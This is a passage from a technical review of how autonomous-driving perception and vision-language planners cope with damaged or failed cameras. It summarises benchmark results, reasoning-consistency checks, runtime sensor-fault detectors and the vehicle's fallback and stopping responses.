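The DriveBench models seldom mentioned the damage on their own. When Xie and colleagues named it in the question, some models replied that they could not determine the answer because of the camera crash. Naming the damage lowered accuracy under Camera Crash by 12.9 points for GPT-4o and 20.9 points for the smaller Qwen2-VL. Some of that drop reflects desirable caution, because the benchmark counts "I cannot tell" as a wrong answer. However, the car's software can only add such a warning to the question if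 it has already detected the fault.

The team also asked the models directly what was wrong with the images or how many cameras had failed. On sensor failures, the larger Qwen2-VL was correct 52% of the time and GPT-4o 44%. The two models fine-tuned for driving, DriveLM-Agent and Dolphins, reached only 9%.

A model can recognise damage without adjusting its answers to it. The smaller LLaVA-1.5 identified the type of weather damage 70% of the time, but its driving answers hardly changed when the question mentioned the damage.

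Xie and colleagues propose a safeguard called Robust Agentic Utilization, in which a vision-language model identifies the damage to an image and chooses a tool to repair it. In snow, this raised the NDS of the BEVFormer detector from 16.9 to 41.3, compared with 51.7 on clean images. When the damage had reduced the number of colours, the repair lowered the score from 36.4 to 29.7. This kind of repair can't help with a black frame, because it contains no image to restore.

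Asking the model about image quality could therefore provide an extra warning about haze or dirt, but these results are too weak for it to serve as the main check on a camera, and a model's failure to mention a problem is not evidence that the images are good.

### RoboDriveBench: damaged images and damaged text

*RoboDriveVLM* (Liao, Qi and colleagues, 2025) tested the paths that models plan instead of their answers to questions. Its benchmark, RoboDriveBench, applies six kinds of sensor corruption to 250 nuScenes scenes: darkness, excess brightness, snow, fog, rain and motion blur. It does not include a dropped camera, and darkness is the closest substitute. Each corruption is applied at three levels, and the results below are averages across them.

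| Planner | Path error, clean | Path error, dark | Path error, motion blur | Collision rate, clean | Collision rate, dark | Collision rate, motion blur |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | 0.66 m | 0.84 m | 1.18 m | 0.13% | 0.35% | 1.18% |
| VAD | 0.72 m | 0.77 m | 0.96 m | 0.22% | 0.45% | 0.62% |
| DriveVLM | 0.69 m | 0.85 m | 0.77 m | 0.29% | 0.50% | 0.38% |
| OpenEMMA | 0.95 m | 1.09 m | 1.09 m | 0.58% | 0.55% | 0.54% |
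| RoboDriveVLM, cameras only | 0.43 m | 0.65 m | 0.53 m | 0.18% | 0.31% | 0.22% |
| RoboDriveVLM, with lidar and radar | 0.39 m | 0.57 m | 0.40 m | 0.14% | 0.25% | 0.16% |

Of the planners tested, only UniAD and VAD have no language model. Liao and colleagues conclude that the language-based planners withstand sensor damage better. They base this mainly on UniAD's collision rate, which rose ninefold under motion blur. The increase is that large partly because UniAD's starting rate was low, and in the dark UniAD still collided less often than DriveVLM or OpenEMMA. The team had to rebuild DriveVLM and adapt OpenEMMA to the same base model, so the originals might score differently.

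The averages don't show how suddenly the error rose in the dark. With lidar and radar, RoboDriveVLM's path error stayed between 0.39 and 0.40 metres at the two milder levels of darkness, then jumped to 0.91 metres at the darkest level, even though darkness left the lidar data intact.

OpenEMMA's error stayed between 1.08 and 1.10 metres under all six kinds of damage. It receives five seconds of the car's speed and steering history as text, and this history may determine most of its path, much as ego status does in other planners.

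Damaging the text could do more harm than damaging the images. When Liao and colleagues deleted random words from the instructions, the camera-only RoboDriveVLM's error rose from 0.43 to 1.92 metres, three times its error in the dark. Corrupting characters in the text raised DriveVLM's error from 0.69 to 1.83 metres.

Some disturbances of the text also stopped the models from producing any valid path. Software can detect such a failure easily.

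### HIDE: covering the hazard or another part of the picture

Damaging the whole image makes the picture worse and may also hide the road user that matters, so tests that do this can't separate the two effects. *Hidden Hazards* (Guo and Song, 2026) separates them with a benchmark called HIDE, which contains 691 nuScenes moments in which a vehicle, pedestrian or cyclist is within 35 metres ahead and close to the path the human driver took. The median distance to the nearest one is 18.8 metres.

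For each scene, the software places a dark, blurred patch, like dirt on the lens, over the hazard. The patch covers up to about a third of the image. In a matched test, the software moves the patch to the far side of the same camera's image, at the same height. Simulated glare is placed in the same two ways, while fog, rain and the overexposure after a tunnel affect the whole image.

Guo and Song tested three VLAs. AutoVLA and Qwen-Drive take four frames from each of three front-facing cameras, spanning the last 1.5 seconds, and plan five seconds ahead. Impromptu-VLA takes only the current front image and text about the car's recent motion, and plans three seconds ahead. A planned path counts as a collision if the car would overlap a hazard's recorded position at the same moment.

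The table shows AutoVLA's results on 688 scenes. "New" counts scenes where only the plan from damaged images collides, and "resolved" counts scenes where only the plan from clean images does.

| Condition | Collision rate | New | Resolved | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 16.1% | – | – | – |
| Patch over the hazard | 20.9% | 39 | 6 | < 0.001 |
| Patch elsewhere | 16.9% | 19 | 14 | 0.487 |
| Moderate glare over the hazard | 19.9% | 34 | 8 | < 0.001 |
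| Moderate glare elsewhere | 15.7% | 20 | 23 | 0.761 |
| Strong glare over the hazard, all four frames | 20.9% | 44 | 11 | < 0.001 |
| Strong glare over the hazard, newest frame only | 16.6% | 28 | 25 | 0.784 |
| Tunnel exit, newest frame only | 16.6% | 27 | 24 | 0.780 |
| Fog | 20.2% | 42 | 14 | < 0.001 |
| Rain | 16.6% | 30 | 27 | 0.791 |

The *p* values come from McNemar's test, which uses only the scenes whose outcome changed. If the patch had no effect, each of those 45 scenes would be equally likely to change in either direction. The probability of a split at least as uneven as 39 to 6 would then be

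$$p=2\sum_{k=0}^{6}\binom{45}{k}\left(\tfrac12\right)^{45}\approx 5\times10^{-7}$$

Covering the hazard with a patch clearly affected AutoVLA's plans, while placing the same patch elsewhere had no measurable effect on collisions. In 92% of the new collisions, the plan covered more distance than the plan made from clean images, by 5.4 metres on average. When strong glare affected only the newest frame, the three earlier frames still showed the hazard, and the collision rate hardly changed.

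AutoVLA's clean collision rate of 16.1% is high, since the human drivers never collided. A likely cause is that AutoVLA often plans to set off while the vehicle in front is still waiting. In Guo and Song's breakdown, the car was standing still in 247 of the 691 scenes, and those scenes account for about 92 of the 111 clean collisions. They suggest instead that the planner extends the car's current speed into a vehicle that the human driver stopped behind, which does not fit these numbers well. The median collision comes 4.5 seconds into the plan, so a car that replans with working cameras could avoid many of them.

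The planners responded differently to a hidden hazard. Each cell shows the change in collision rate, in percentage points, followed by the change in distance covered.

| Planner | Clean collision rate | Patch over the hazard | Patch elsewhere | Fog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | 16.1% | +4.8, +0.64 m | +0.7, −0.03 m | +4.1, +0.07 m |
| Qwen-Drive | 2.4% | +0.6, −1.10 m | −0.1, +0.02 m | +8.7, +0.23 m |
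| Impromptu-VLA | 0.0% | 0.0, +0.62 m | 0.0, +0.42 m | 0.0, +0.63 m |

AutoVLA and Impromptu-VLA kept or raised their speed when the patch hid the hazard. Qwen-Drive slowed down, and its collision rate did not rise significantly (*p* = 0.541). Impromptu-VLA's short plans never collided in its 134 scenes, so only its speed can show the patch's effect.

Glare away from the hazard raised Qwen-Drive's collision rate by 2.8 points, a significant change that contradicts the paper's general claim that damage elsewhere leaves plans unchanged. In 1,004 real night scenes, the model still slowed when a patch hid the hazard, but its collision rate was 9.0 points higher than when the patch was elsewhere. The rise in collision rate in fog is less certain because it did not recur in a later set of scenes.

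### Refilling lost regions from the last clean frame

Since earlier clean frames protected AutoVLA, Guo and Song built a repair called temporal reference fill (TRF). It requires no training and keeps the last clean frame *R* from each camera as a reference. The software divides the new frame *F* into small blocks and marks a block as lost in either of two cases:

- More than half of its pixels are overexposed, compared with less than a fifth in the reference.
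- It has less than 35% of the reference's texture, provided that the reference had enough texture there to compare.

If *M* marks the lost blocks and *a* is their share of the picture, the repaired frame is

$$\hat F=\begin{cases}F & a=0\\ F\odot(1-M)+R'\odot M & 0<a\le 0.25\\ R & a>0.25\end{cases}$$

where *R′* is the reference shifted to match the current view. TRF fills small gaps and replaces the whole frame when more than a quarter is lost.

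On 600 scenes, TRF lowered AutoVLA's rate of collisions with a hidden hazard from 21.0% to 16.0%, preventing 42 collisions and causing 12 new ones (*p* < 0.001). A later version, TRF-G, omits the shift because it distorted nearby objects, and uses a haze-removal method for fog. Guo and Song finalized TRF-G's design before testing it on 599 other scenes.

| Condition | AutoVLA, no repair | AutoVLA, TRF-G | Qwen-Drive, no repair | Qwen-Drive, TRF-G |
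|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 19.8% | 20.7% | 5.2% | 4.3% |
| Patch over the hazard | 25.6% | 21.5% | 13.4% | 7.3% |
| Strong glare over the hazard | 25.3% | 23.4% | 11.5% | 7.7% |
| Fog | 20.8% | 20.5% | 5.2% | 4.2% |

The improvements with a patch were significant for both planners, but the improvement under glare was significant only for Qwen-Drive. TRF-G's average collision rate across all eight columns and conditions was 13.7%, lower than the 15.3% of the best trained restoration network. It takes 127 milliseconds per frame on one processor core, which is too slow to keep up with a camera running at 12 frames per second but fast enough for a planner that reads two.

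The result depends heavily on low speeds. With a patch on the image, the detector marked about a third of the picture as lost, so TRF often replaced the whole frame with one that was two seconds old. In that time, a car moves less than 4 metres at HIDE's median speed of 1.9 m/s, but 28 metres at 50 km/h. If a planner can tolerate a 3-metre error for a stationary obstacle, an old frame remains usable for about 1.6 seconds at the median speed but only 0.2 seconds at 50 km/h.

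HIDE did not test a dead camera, and TRF-G's rules would handle one badly. TRF-G classifies a frame as foggy when more than half of it has lost its texture and little of it is overexposed. A black frame meets both conditions, so TRF-G would try to remove haze from it. The simpler TRF would pass on the last clean frame, but its published procedure sets no limit on that frame's age. After a permanent failure, the planner would keep receiving the same picture, with the dangers of a frozen view.

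Short-term refill is therefore most useful for brief, partial losses at low speed. It needs an age limit that shortens as speed rises, and it must mark the old parts of the picture for the planner. Otherwise, it may remove useful caution. With a hidden hazard, TRF restored Qwen-Drive's usual speed on the 600 original scenes, and the collision rate went from 3.3% to 4.2%, though the change was not significant.

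### When the written reasoning changes

A VLA's written reasoning may offer another warning sign. *Lost in Fog* (Priyadershi and Frtunikj, 2026) studied Alpamayo R1, an NVIDIA model that outputs a short explanation and a path of 64 points covering 6.4 seconds. The researchers ran it on 1,996 recorded scenarios, first with clean images and then with eight kinds of damage: four levels of noise, two changes in brightness and two levels of fog. They did not test a dead camera.

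In 5,443 of the 15,968 comparisons, the damage changed the wording of the explanation. The path then deviated from the clean one by 21.8 metres on average, against 4.1 metres when the explanation stayed the same. These figures are not distances at a single point. The paper's measure combines the shifts of all 64 points:

$$D=\sqrt{\sum_{t=1}^{64}\lVert \mathbf p_t-\mathbf p'_t\rVert^2}$$

If every point moves by the same distance, *D* is eight times that distance, so 21.8 metres corresponds to a shift of about 2.7 metres per point, and 4.1 metres to about 0.5 metres. Even under the heaviest noise, the average distance from the recorded human path rose only from 2.00 to 2.30 metres. The difference between changed and unchanged explanations is still fivefold, but the paths moved much less than the values of *D* suggest.

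Priyadershi and Frtunikj then treated any change in the explanation as an alarm for paths with *D* above 5 metres.

| Damage | Explanations that changed | Large deviations caught | False alarms among the other cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light noise | 18.1% | 78.7% | 4.1% |
| Darkness | 39.0% | 63.5% | 12.8% |
| Heavy fog | 33.8% | 60.0% | 10.2% |
| Heaviest noise | 52.7% | 63.3% | 27.1% |

The alarm became less reliable as the noise grew. One explanation changed from "Keep distance to the lead vehicle because it is directly ahead" to "Keep lane to continue driving since no critical agent needs attention". The model no longer detected the vehicle, but the second explanation was worded as confidently as the first.

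A car can't use this alarm directly, because it has no clean copy of a damaged image to compare with. Priyadershi and Frtunikj suggest comparing explanations from consecutive moments instead. If a camera dies, the explanation might change once, when the picture goes black, and then stay the same because the input no longer changes. The software would have to keep the alarm on after that first change, because the model could keep repeating the same explanation while the camera is still dead. It would also have to distinguish a fault from an ordinary change in traffic.

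### When the reasoning and the path agree

Another check compares the model's explanation with the path it planned at the same moment. Yu, Feng and Elbaum (2026), in *Drive the Thoughts*, did this for 150 outputs of the newer Alpamayo 1.5, with working cameras in realistic simulated scenes. People judged 50 of the explanations unreliable, and 43 of those relied on something the images did not support, such as a vehicle ahead that was actually in the next lane. Of the 100 reliable explanations, 26 did not match the planned path.

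The team then gave a language model the explanation, the path and the position of the lane, and asked it whether they were consistent. The best version flagged 7 of the 9 unsafe paths among those 100 cases, but also wrongly flagged 18 of the 91 safe ones. In the 2 unsafe cases it missed, the path did what the explanation described.

A lost camera could easily produce such an agreement. If the front view is black, the model may write that the lane is clear and plan a path straight through the stopped van. The consistency check would accept this output because the statement and the path contain the same error. Yu and colleagues also relied on people to remove the unreliable explanations first, a step that a moving car would have to automate. Checks on the reasoning can add warnings, but they cannot replace the independent veto on paths that no working sensor has shown to be clear.

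## Detecting at run time that a sensor has failed

The software must detect a sensor failure before it can mask a dead view, mark a sector as unknown or veto a path that lacks evidence. No single test catches every failure, so a car needs checks at several points between the lens and the planner.

| Layer | What goes in | Test | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Link | Frame counters, timestamps and checksums | Did each frame arrive intact, in order and on time? | A covered lens, or a picture frozen inside the camera |
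| Image | Pixels | Are brightness, texture and change normal? | Thin or gradual dirt, or an old picture that looks normal |
| Model | Internal features and outputs | Do they resemble those from reliable frames? | Frozen frames, and faults the model saw in training |
| Cross-sensor | Measurements from several sensors, and the map | Do they agree wherever both can see? | Areas that one sensor covers alone, and faults with a shared cause |

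### Link checks

The simplest check is a heartbeat, a regular signal that the camera is still running. If the signal stops for longer than a set time, the computer raises an alarm. For a camera that delivers 12 frames per second, a limit of three frame intervals triggers the alarm after 0.25 seconds. A car at 50 km/h travels 3.5 metres in that time.

MIPI Alliance's *MIPI CSE Adds Functional Safety to Automotive Image Sensor Data Streams* describes a standard set of further checks. MIPI is an industry group that standardises camera interfaces. Its specification adds three items to the image data:

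- A 32-bit checksum, which the camera calculates from the data and the computer calculates again on arrival. Random damage produces a matching checksum only about once in 4.3 billion cases.
- A frame counter. The sequence 41, 42, 44 reveals a lost frame, and 41, 42, 42 reveals a duplicate.
- A message counter that also serves as a timeout, in case the transmission stops or sticks.

These checks help a carmaker meet levels B to D (the strictest) of ISO 26262, the functional-safety standard for road vehicles. The link itself can be very reliable. MIPI Alliance (2025) puts the error rate for its long-distance camera cable standard at one error over the life of the vehicle.

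A camera with mud on its lens passes all of these checks, because every frame is new, complete and on time. So does a camera with a stuck shutter that sends black frames. A frozen picture also passes if the fault occurs before the camera numbers the frame. For example, if the image signal processor stalls and sends the same picture again, the camera may give each copy a new number and timestamp and a valid checksum.

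Link checks also cannot catch an old frame left in the driver software's memory buffer, because the link delivered it correctly. The software therefore needs to check the frame's age again just before the model reads it. It needs to measure that age from the time of capture, because a timestamp recording when a program copied the frame would make an old frame look new.

### Brightness, texture and change between frames

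Image checks look for camera faults in the pixels. Average brightness can reveal a completely black or white image. Texture, measured as the average difference between neighbouring pixels, falls when something covers the lens. Autoware Foundation's *image diagnostics*, part of an open-source driving system, applies such checks to each block of the image, so it can locate a fault within the view. Its documentation describes the program as a proof of concept and lists detecting raindrops and dust as future work.

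A frozen picture has normal brightness and texture, so the software has to compare it with the previous frame. *A Novel No-reference Video Quality Metric for Evaluating Temporal Jerkiness* (2014) notes that repeated frames can differ slightly after display and recapture, and recommends a small threshold instead of checking for a difference of exactly zero. With a threshold, slow, smooth motion can look like a freeze. The car's speed, measured by its wheel sensors, helps tell the two apart. An unchanged front view is suspicious at 50 km/h but normal at a red light, although image noise should still vary in a live picture.

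### Comparison with a clean reference

A fixed limit for brightness or texture does not suit both a sunny street and a dark one. In *Clean-Reference Streaming Detection of Lens Occlusion and Photometric Transitions*, Ma, Yan and Wu (2026) instead used simple image statistics to compare each frame with the recent past. They built the detector for fixed surveillance cameras.

The detector calculates the mean brightness μ, on a scale from 0 to 255, and the texture *g* of each frame. It compares them with μ\* and *g*\*, the averages over the last 12 frames that raised no alarm. It reports a covered lens if three conditions hold together:

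$$g<0.45\,g^\star,\qquad 20<|\mu-\mu^\star|\le 45,\qquad 60\le\mu\le120$$

If the reference has a brightness of 110 and a texture of 10, a smear that changes them to 80 and 3 meets all three conditions. Another check then rejects the alarm if the pattern of light suggests a lighting change. Frames that raise an alarm never enter the reference, so a lasting obstruction cannot become part of it. When the team let every frame update the reference, the detector stopped reporting a cover that was still in place.

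The limits suit the faults that the team chose to detect, but they can miss a black frame. Its brightness is below 60, so the covered-lens test does not flag it. A separate test detects brightness changes of more than 80 levels, which would catch a camera that went black on a street with a mean brightness of 110. On a dimmer street with a mean of 70, neither test would fire, and the black frames would enter the reference. The detector also has a test for very dark frames, but runs it only during startup. A car would need to run that test all the time, with an allowance for unlit roads.

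| Test material | Faults detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 320 generated sequences | 71.3% | 6.9% of sequences without a fault |
| 360 harder sequences, with thresholds chosen on the same data | 92.5% | 2.5% of sequences without a fault |
| 576 tampering events in public video from two cameras | 4.2% | 3.9% to 4.9% of normal frames |
| 9.09 hours of normal recordings | – | None |

Most of the 576 events were outside the detector's declared scope, including moved cameras and covers that changed the brightness too much or too little. The detector caught six of the nine covers in scope. Over 103 detections of generated faults, the median delay was zero frames and the longest was 10, or 0.8 seconds at 12 frames per second. These figures exclude missed faults.

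Detection is also harder on a moving car, because driving into a tunnel changes brightness and texture within a few frames, and dirt may build up over minutes. At 12 frames per second, a 12-frame reference covers only one second, so it would adapt to the dirt without raising an alarm. Comparing the cameras with one another would help with both problems, because a tunnel darkens all the views at nearly the same time, whereas mud usually darkens one.

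For lidar, Autoware Foundation's *blockage_diag* looks for regions that return no laser pulses and uses their location to determine whether something is blocking the sensor. Location matters because open sky also returns no pulses, while the road near the car normally reflects them.

### Learned soiling detectors

A neural network can learn to recognise faults that simple statistics confuse with ordinary scenes. In *VALISENS*, Wan, Keen and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers on public driving images, recordings from reliability tests and faults they produced physically. The classes included bad weather, dirt, ice, fogging and permanent defects of the image sensor. The version they chose was 96.7% accurate and took 10 milliseconds per image. An older statistical method was 84.2% accurate and took 74 milliseconds.

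The team also measured how such faults affect object detection. On small sets of 50 to 60 road images each, mAP was 0.65 with a clear lens, 0.54 with a broken lens and 0.28 with a leaf covering part of the lens. The classifier's accuracy figure does not measure how often it would raise a false alarm during normal driving, when almost every frame is clean.

A single label for the whole image also does not show the planner which part of the view is missing. NVIDIA's ClearSightNet produces a mask of the affected regions that separates areas with no usable information, such as those behind mud, from areas with reduced visibility, such as those behind water droplets. With this mask, the record of observed areas could mark the muddy region as unknown and keep the rest of the view. Guo and Song's detector also locates lost regions, by comparing texture with the last clean frame.

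Published scores for soiling detectors may be too high. *Soiling detection for Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (Beránek, Diviš and Gruber, 2025) found imprecise labels and data leakage in WoodScape, a dataset for this task. Leakage means that information from the test data also appears in the training data, so a network can score well by memorising it. The paper also found that marking soiled regions in detail worked better than classifying square tiles of the image.

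A detector that works on one camera may not work on another. Ma and colleagues fine-tuned an image network on footage from one surveillance camera, and it detected 89.0% of tampered frames from later days, with false alarms on 4.9% of normal ones. On a second camera, every threshold that detected any tampering also raised false alarms on at least 5% of normal frames. Cameras around a car have different lenses and views, so engineers need to test the detector at each position separately.

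### Permanently dark pixels

Many image sensors have a few columns of pixels under an opaque cover. The camera uses them to measure the signal the sensor produces without light. Because the scene cannot affect these pixels, a sudden change in their values points to an electrical problem.

*Lightweight Detection of Electromagnetic Signal Injection Attacks on Image Sensors* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses a sensor's dark pixels to detect deliberate radio interference, which can add noise or make whole rows of the image disappear. The standard deviation of these pixels averaged 1.5 under normal conditions and 40.4 under attack. On the main sensor, a threshold of about 3 missed 2.7% of attacked frames and raised false alarms on 2.7% of normal ones. This equal error rate ranged from 0.9% to 4.2% across four sensor models. The check took about 0.14 milliseconds per frame on a Raspberry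 Pi, a small low-cost computer.

The team ran these tests in a laboratory, with an antenna within 20 centimetres of the sensor. They also had to cover ordinary pixels to imitate dark ones, since most commercial sensors do not give users access to their dark pixels.

Dark pixels cannot reveal a dirty lens because they receive no light. They might help distinguish a dark road from a dead feed, although the team did not test this. A working sensor produces a small, varying signal even in darkness, while a frame that software has filled with zeros has no such variation. If the picture is frozen, the noise in the dark pixels should repeat exactly from frame to frame.

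### Why confidence does not reveal a missed object

If a detector misses a delivery van, it produces no box for the van, so there is no low confidence score to warn the planner. The remaining boxes may all have high scores. *Failing to Learn* (2017) noted that confidence-based methods cannot directly flag missed objects, and used spatial and temporal information instead.

Lowering the reporting threshold does not solve the problem. Most of a detector's queries match no object and score low in every frame, so a low score at the van's position looks much like the low scores on empty road.

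Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati (2026), in *TRIM*, measured how poorly a detector's confidence reveals its errors. They tested CenterPoint, a lidar detector, on nuScenes and labelled a frame as an error if the detector missed any road user within 50 metres ahead and 5.5 metres to either side. They scored each monitor by its AUROC, the probability that it rates a random error frame as more suspicious than a random good one. Low confidence scored 0.436, worse than the 0.5 expected from guessing, probably because frames with more objects contain both more misses and more high-scoring boxes.

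### Monitoring the model's features

TRIM monitors the detector's internal features. It calculates the mean, standard deviation, maximum and two percentiles of each feature channel. A small network takes these statistics as input over four frames, spanning 1.5 seconds. The best version reached an AUROC of 0.704, compared with 0.686 for a single frame.

An out-of-distribution score is a simpler alternative that measures how unusual the features are. Yatbaz and colleagues compared a frame's feature summary **e** with the 50 most similar summaries **e**<sub>i</sub> from training frames without errors:

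$$d(\mathbf e)=\frac{1}{50}\sum_{i=1}^{50}\lVert\mathbf e-\mathbf e_i\rVert^2$$

A large distance suggests unfamiliar input. This score reached an AUROC of 0.617.

*LFA* (Keser and Knoll, 2026) presents a similar monitor for two camera detectors that predict 2D bounding boxes. Its network learns how to weight features from different depths of the detector. The table compares the monitor's results on the KITTI and BDD100K driving datasets with those of TRIM.

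| Detector and dataset | AUROC, confidence | AUROC, features | Error frames missed by the feature monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| DETR, KITTI | 0.85 | 0.91 | 21.0% |
| Faster R-CNN, KITTI | 0.74 | 0.84 | 19.9% |
| DETR, BDD100K | 0.80 | 0.80 | 13.2% |
| Faster R-CNN, BDD100K | 0.70 | 0.72 | 3.1% |
| CenterPoint, nuScenes (TRIM) | 0.44 | 0.70 | 33.9% |

Confidence was more informative in Keser and Knoll's tests, perhaps because their baseline learned from the scores instead of using only the highest one. The baseline may detect difficult frames in general, but it cannot locate the missing object.

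A monitor that misses few errors can also raise many false alarms. When Yatbaz and colleagues set TRIM to catch 95% of the frames with errors, it also flagged 75.9% of the frames without errors. In their test set of 6,019 frames, that amounts to about 872 correct alarms and 3,872 false ones. Only 18% of the alarms would be correct, barely more than the 15% expected from flagging frames at random.

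These tests measured ordinary misses with working sensors. A dead camera should change the features much more and be easier to detect, but neither team tested one. A frozen view could still go undetected, because each repeated frame is a realistic image with familiar features. If modality dropout added blank images to the training data, a monitor that learned from the same data may also treat blank input as normal.

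Uncertainty outputs can also miss a sensor failure. For example, VG-SAF's uncertainty output estimates the likely error of the path, which can stay small even without images. Changes in a vision-language model's written reasoning are also only an indirect sign that sensor data is missing.

### Disagreement between sensors

A separate sensor can provide evidence of a failure that the model's confidence does not. If lidar returns a dense group of points 40 metres ahead and the camera detector reports no object there, the detector may be at fault. This comparison needs separate data from each sensor because, as Possenti and colleagues point out, fusion can hide the effects of a fault without identifying the faulty sensor.

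Comparing two sensors can reveal a disagreement but not which sensor is wrong. A third sensor can help identify the faulty one. If lidar and radar agree with each other but both disagree with the camera, the camera is the most likely source of the error. *Monitoring of Perception Systems* (2022) generalises this idea with a diagnostic graph, which connects each test to the components whose failure could affect it. An algorithm then looks for the set of faults that best explains the test results.

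The comparison program can be much simpler than the main detector. *Safe Perception* (2022) filters a lidar point cloud and turns it into a grid of occupied areas to find objects that the main system missed. Without the filtering, road surface that looks like an obstacle would cause false alarms. *Verifiable Obstacle Detection* (Bansal, Kim and colleagues, 2022) derives strict limits on what a lidar algorithm without a neural network can detect. Engineers can use such limits to determine which obstacles the check covers, which is much harder with a large network.

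Lidar can also check objects that the camera does report. In an experiment in *Certified Control* (2021), one strip of tape lay on the ground and another on a raised platform, and together they looked like a normal lane to the camera. The monitor rejected the lane because the lidar measurements showed that one strip was not on the ground.

Sensors may disagree simply because one has a blocked view. *Fault-Tolerant Perception for Automated Driving A Lightweight Monitoring Approach* (2021) added position errors to the list of objects in nuScenes scenes and checked the list against lidar. The check detected only about 90% of even the large errors, because other objects partly or fully hid the remaining misplaced objects from the lidar.

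A visibility map can prevent some wrong alerts by marking where each sensor has a clear line of sight. Börger, Zapf and colleagues (2022), in *Sensor Visibility Estimation*, tested such maps with a radar mounted above a motorway. Among vehicles that the radar failed to detect, a flat map marked 61% as visible, and a map that included height marked 36%. A monitor using the better map would still wrongly flag the working radar in more than a third of these cases. The test covered one minute of traffic and 41 vehicles.

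The camera system's output can also be compared with a stored map. If the map contains a junction and a kerb that are missing from the output, the camera's view may be blocked. This check is weaker when the system has memorised the street, as the planners in Poh and colleagues' tests had, because its output could then match the map even when the view is blocked.

### How waiting for more frames changes the false-alarm rate

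An error rate of 1% per frame sounds low, but a camera at 12 frames per second delivers 43,200 frames an hour, so about 432 of them would fail the test by mistake. The usual remedy is to wait for several bad frames in a row. If mistakes on different frames are independent and each has probability *p*, the number of false alarms per hour is

$$A_k=43{,}200\,(1-p)\,p^k$$

where *k* is the number of consecutive bad frames needed. The factor 1 − *p* ensures that each run of bad frames counts only once. With *p* = 0.01, one bad frame gives 428 false alarms an hour, and three in a row give 0.043, or one every 23 hours. The cost is two more frame intervals, or 0.17 seconds, in which a car at 50 km/h travels 2.3 metres.

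The delay grows if the test misses some bad frames. If it has a 50% chance of detecting each bad frame, independently of the others, it takes 14 frames on average to detect three in a row, which is 1.2 seconds or 16 metres of driving.

In practice, mistakes in consecutive frames are rarely independent, because a condition that causes one, such as low sun, is usually still there in the next frame. Suppose 1% of frames still fail the test by mistake, but after one such frame, the next also fails with probability 0.8. The mistakes then come in runs that last five frames on average, and there are 43,200 × 0.01 × 0.2 ≈ 86 runs an hour. The share of runs that last at least *k* frames is 0.8<sup>*k*−1</sup>.

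| Bad frames needed in a row | Added delay | False alarms per hour, independent | False alarms per hour, correlated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 s | 428 | 86 |
| 2 | 0.08 s | 4.3 | 69 |
| 3 | 0.17 s | 0.043 | 55 |
| 12 | 0.92 s | Practically 0 | 7 |

With three frames, the simple calculation, which assumes that errors in different frames are independent, underestimates the false alarms by a factor of about 1,300. Zhang, Yang and their co-authors made the same assumption when they raised their 2.7% error rate to the power of 30 and concluded that an attack could almost never escape detection for a full second. But if a kind of interference leaves the dark pixels below the threshold in one frame, it may do so in all 30. Similarly, a test that misses one black frame will probably miss the next.

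Ma and colleagues tried requiring two or three consecutive frames to trigger one of their detector's tests for sudden scene changes. The false-alarm rate stayed at 6.9%, and detection fell slightly. They did not apply the rule to the detector's other tests.

Combining tests with different weaknesses is usually more useful than repeating one test. Low sun may cause a brightness check to give a false alarm for several seconds, but it does not stop the frame counter or create an obstacle in the radar data. A missing heartbeat can trigger an alarm quickly because ordinary scenes do not interrupt the heartbeat. A drop in texture needs confirmation from another camera or sensor because an ordinary scene can also cause it.

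Engineers also need to measure false alarms per hour on continuous drives, since per-frame rates do not show how mistakes cluster. Zero false alarms in *T* hours give a 95% upper limit of about 3/*T* per hour. For the 9.09 hours in Ma and colleagues' test, the limit is 0.33 per hour for each camera, or up to about two false alarms an hour on a car with six cameras. Showing that the rate is below one in 1,000 hours would take about 3,000 hours without a false alarm.

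Measuring detection rates requires similar tests with faults that last for many frames, but recordings of real hardware and software faults are scarce. Possenti and colleagues' toolkit can add 94 kinds of simulated fault to camera, lidar and radar recordings, in bursts and at four levels of severity. It labels every affected frame, so engineers can measure how many failures a monitor detects and how long it takes to detect each one.

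## What the vehicle must do after a failure, and what has happened on the road

Once the software detects a failed camera, the car can keep driving with limits on its speed and manoeuvres, hand control to a human, or bring itself to a minimal risk condition, the stable, stopped state a vehicle must reach when it can no longer drive safely. The response depends on what the remaining sensors cover, how fast the car is moving and whether anyone is ready to take over.

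### Carry on, hand over or stop

HORIBA MIRA (2023), a British vehicle-engineering company, recommends a "Minimum Equipment List" for each driving mode. The list names the subsystems that must be free of faults for the car to drive in that mode. A car can have several modes, so a fault may move it into a more limited one instead of stopping it. For a car with the sensors of the nuScenes vehicles, the responses might look like this:

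| What fails | What the car still has | Reasonable response |
|---|---|---|
| One rear side camera | Full view ahead, lidar and radar | Carry on, without lane changes to that side |
| Front camera | Lidar to 70 metres and radar, but no view of traffic lights ahead | Slow down, avoid junctions with signals and stop at the next safe place |
| Front camera, on a car with no lidar or radar | The last good image of the road ahead | Brake at once, within the road last seen to be clear |
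| Driving computer | Only equipment that works without it | A separate controller stops the car |

In the last case, the driving system has lost its computing or its backup power and can no longer choose where to stop. *Minimal Risk Condition Behaviors* (2019) therefore holds that it cannot achieve a minimal risk condition, and calls the resulting stop in the car's path a "failure mitigation strategy" instead. *Minimal Risk Condition for Safety Assurance of Automated Driving Systems* argues for a hierarchy of minimal risk conditions to suit different degradations. A parking space might come first, then the hard shoulder, with a stop in the lane as the last resort.

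In driver assistance, unlike automated driving, the human is responsible throughout. The United Nations rules for driver control assistance systems state that responsibility does not transfer to the system, and that the system may not recognise some environmental conditions. If a camera fails, the system must detect the failure and warn the driver, who should already be watching the road. UN delegates endorsed wider uses of such systems in January 2026. The road-safety group ETSC criticised the decision in *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules opens door* (2026), calling the technology "risky".

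Some automated systems let the driver look away until the car signals them to take over. These systems have to keep driving safely while the driver puts down a phone and works out what is happening. A driverless taxi has no one to take over, so it must reach a safe stop by itself.

### The stopping budget

After a camera fails, a car's stopping distance is the distance it travels before the software detects the failure, plus its braking distance. If the software waits for three missed frames from a camera that delivers 10 per second, detection takes 0.3 seconds. At 25 m/s (90 km/h), the car travels 7.5 metres in that time, and braking at 4 m/s² takes another 78 metres and 6.25 seconds.

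| Speed | Distance during three missed frames | Braking distance at 4 m/s² | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 km/h | 4 m | 24 m | 28 m |
| 90 km/h | 7.5 m | 78 m | 86 m |
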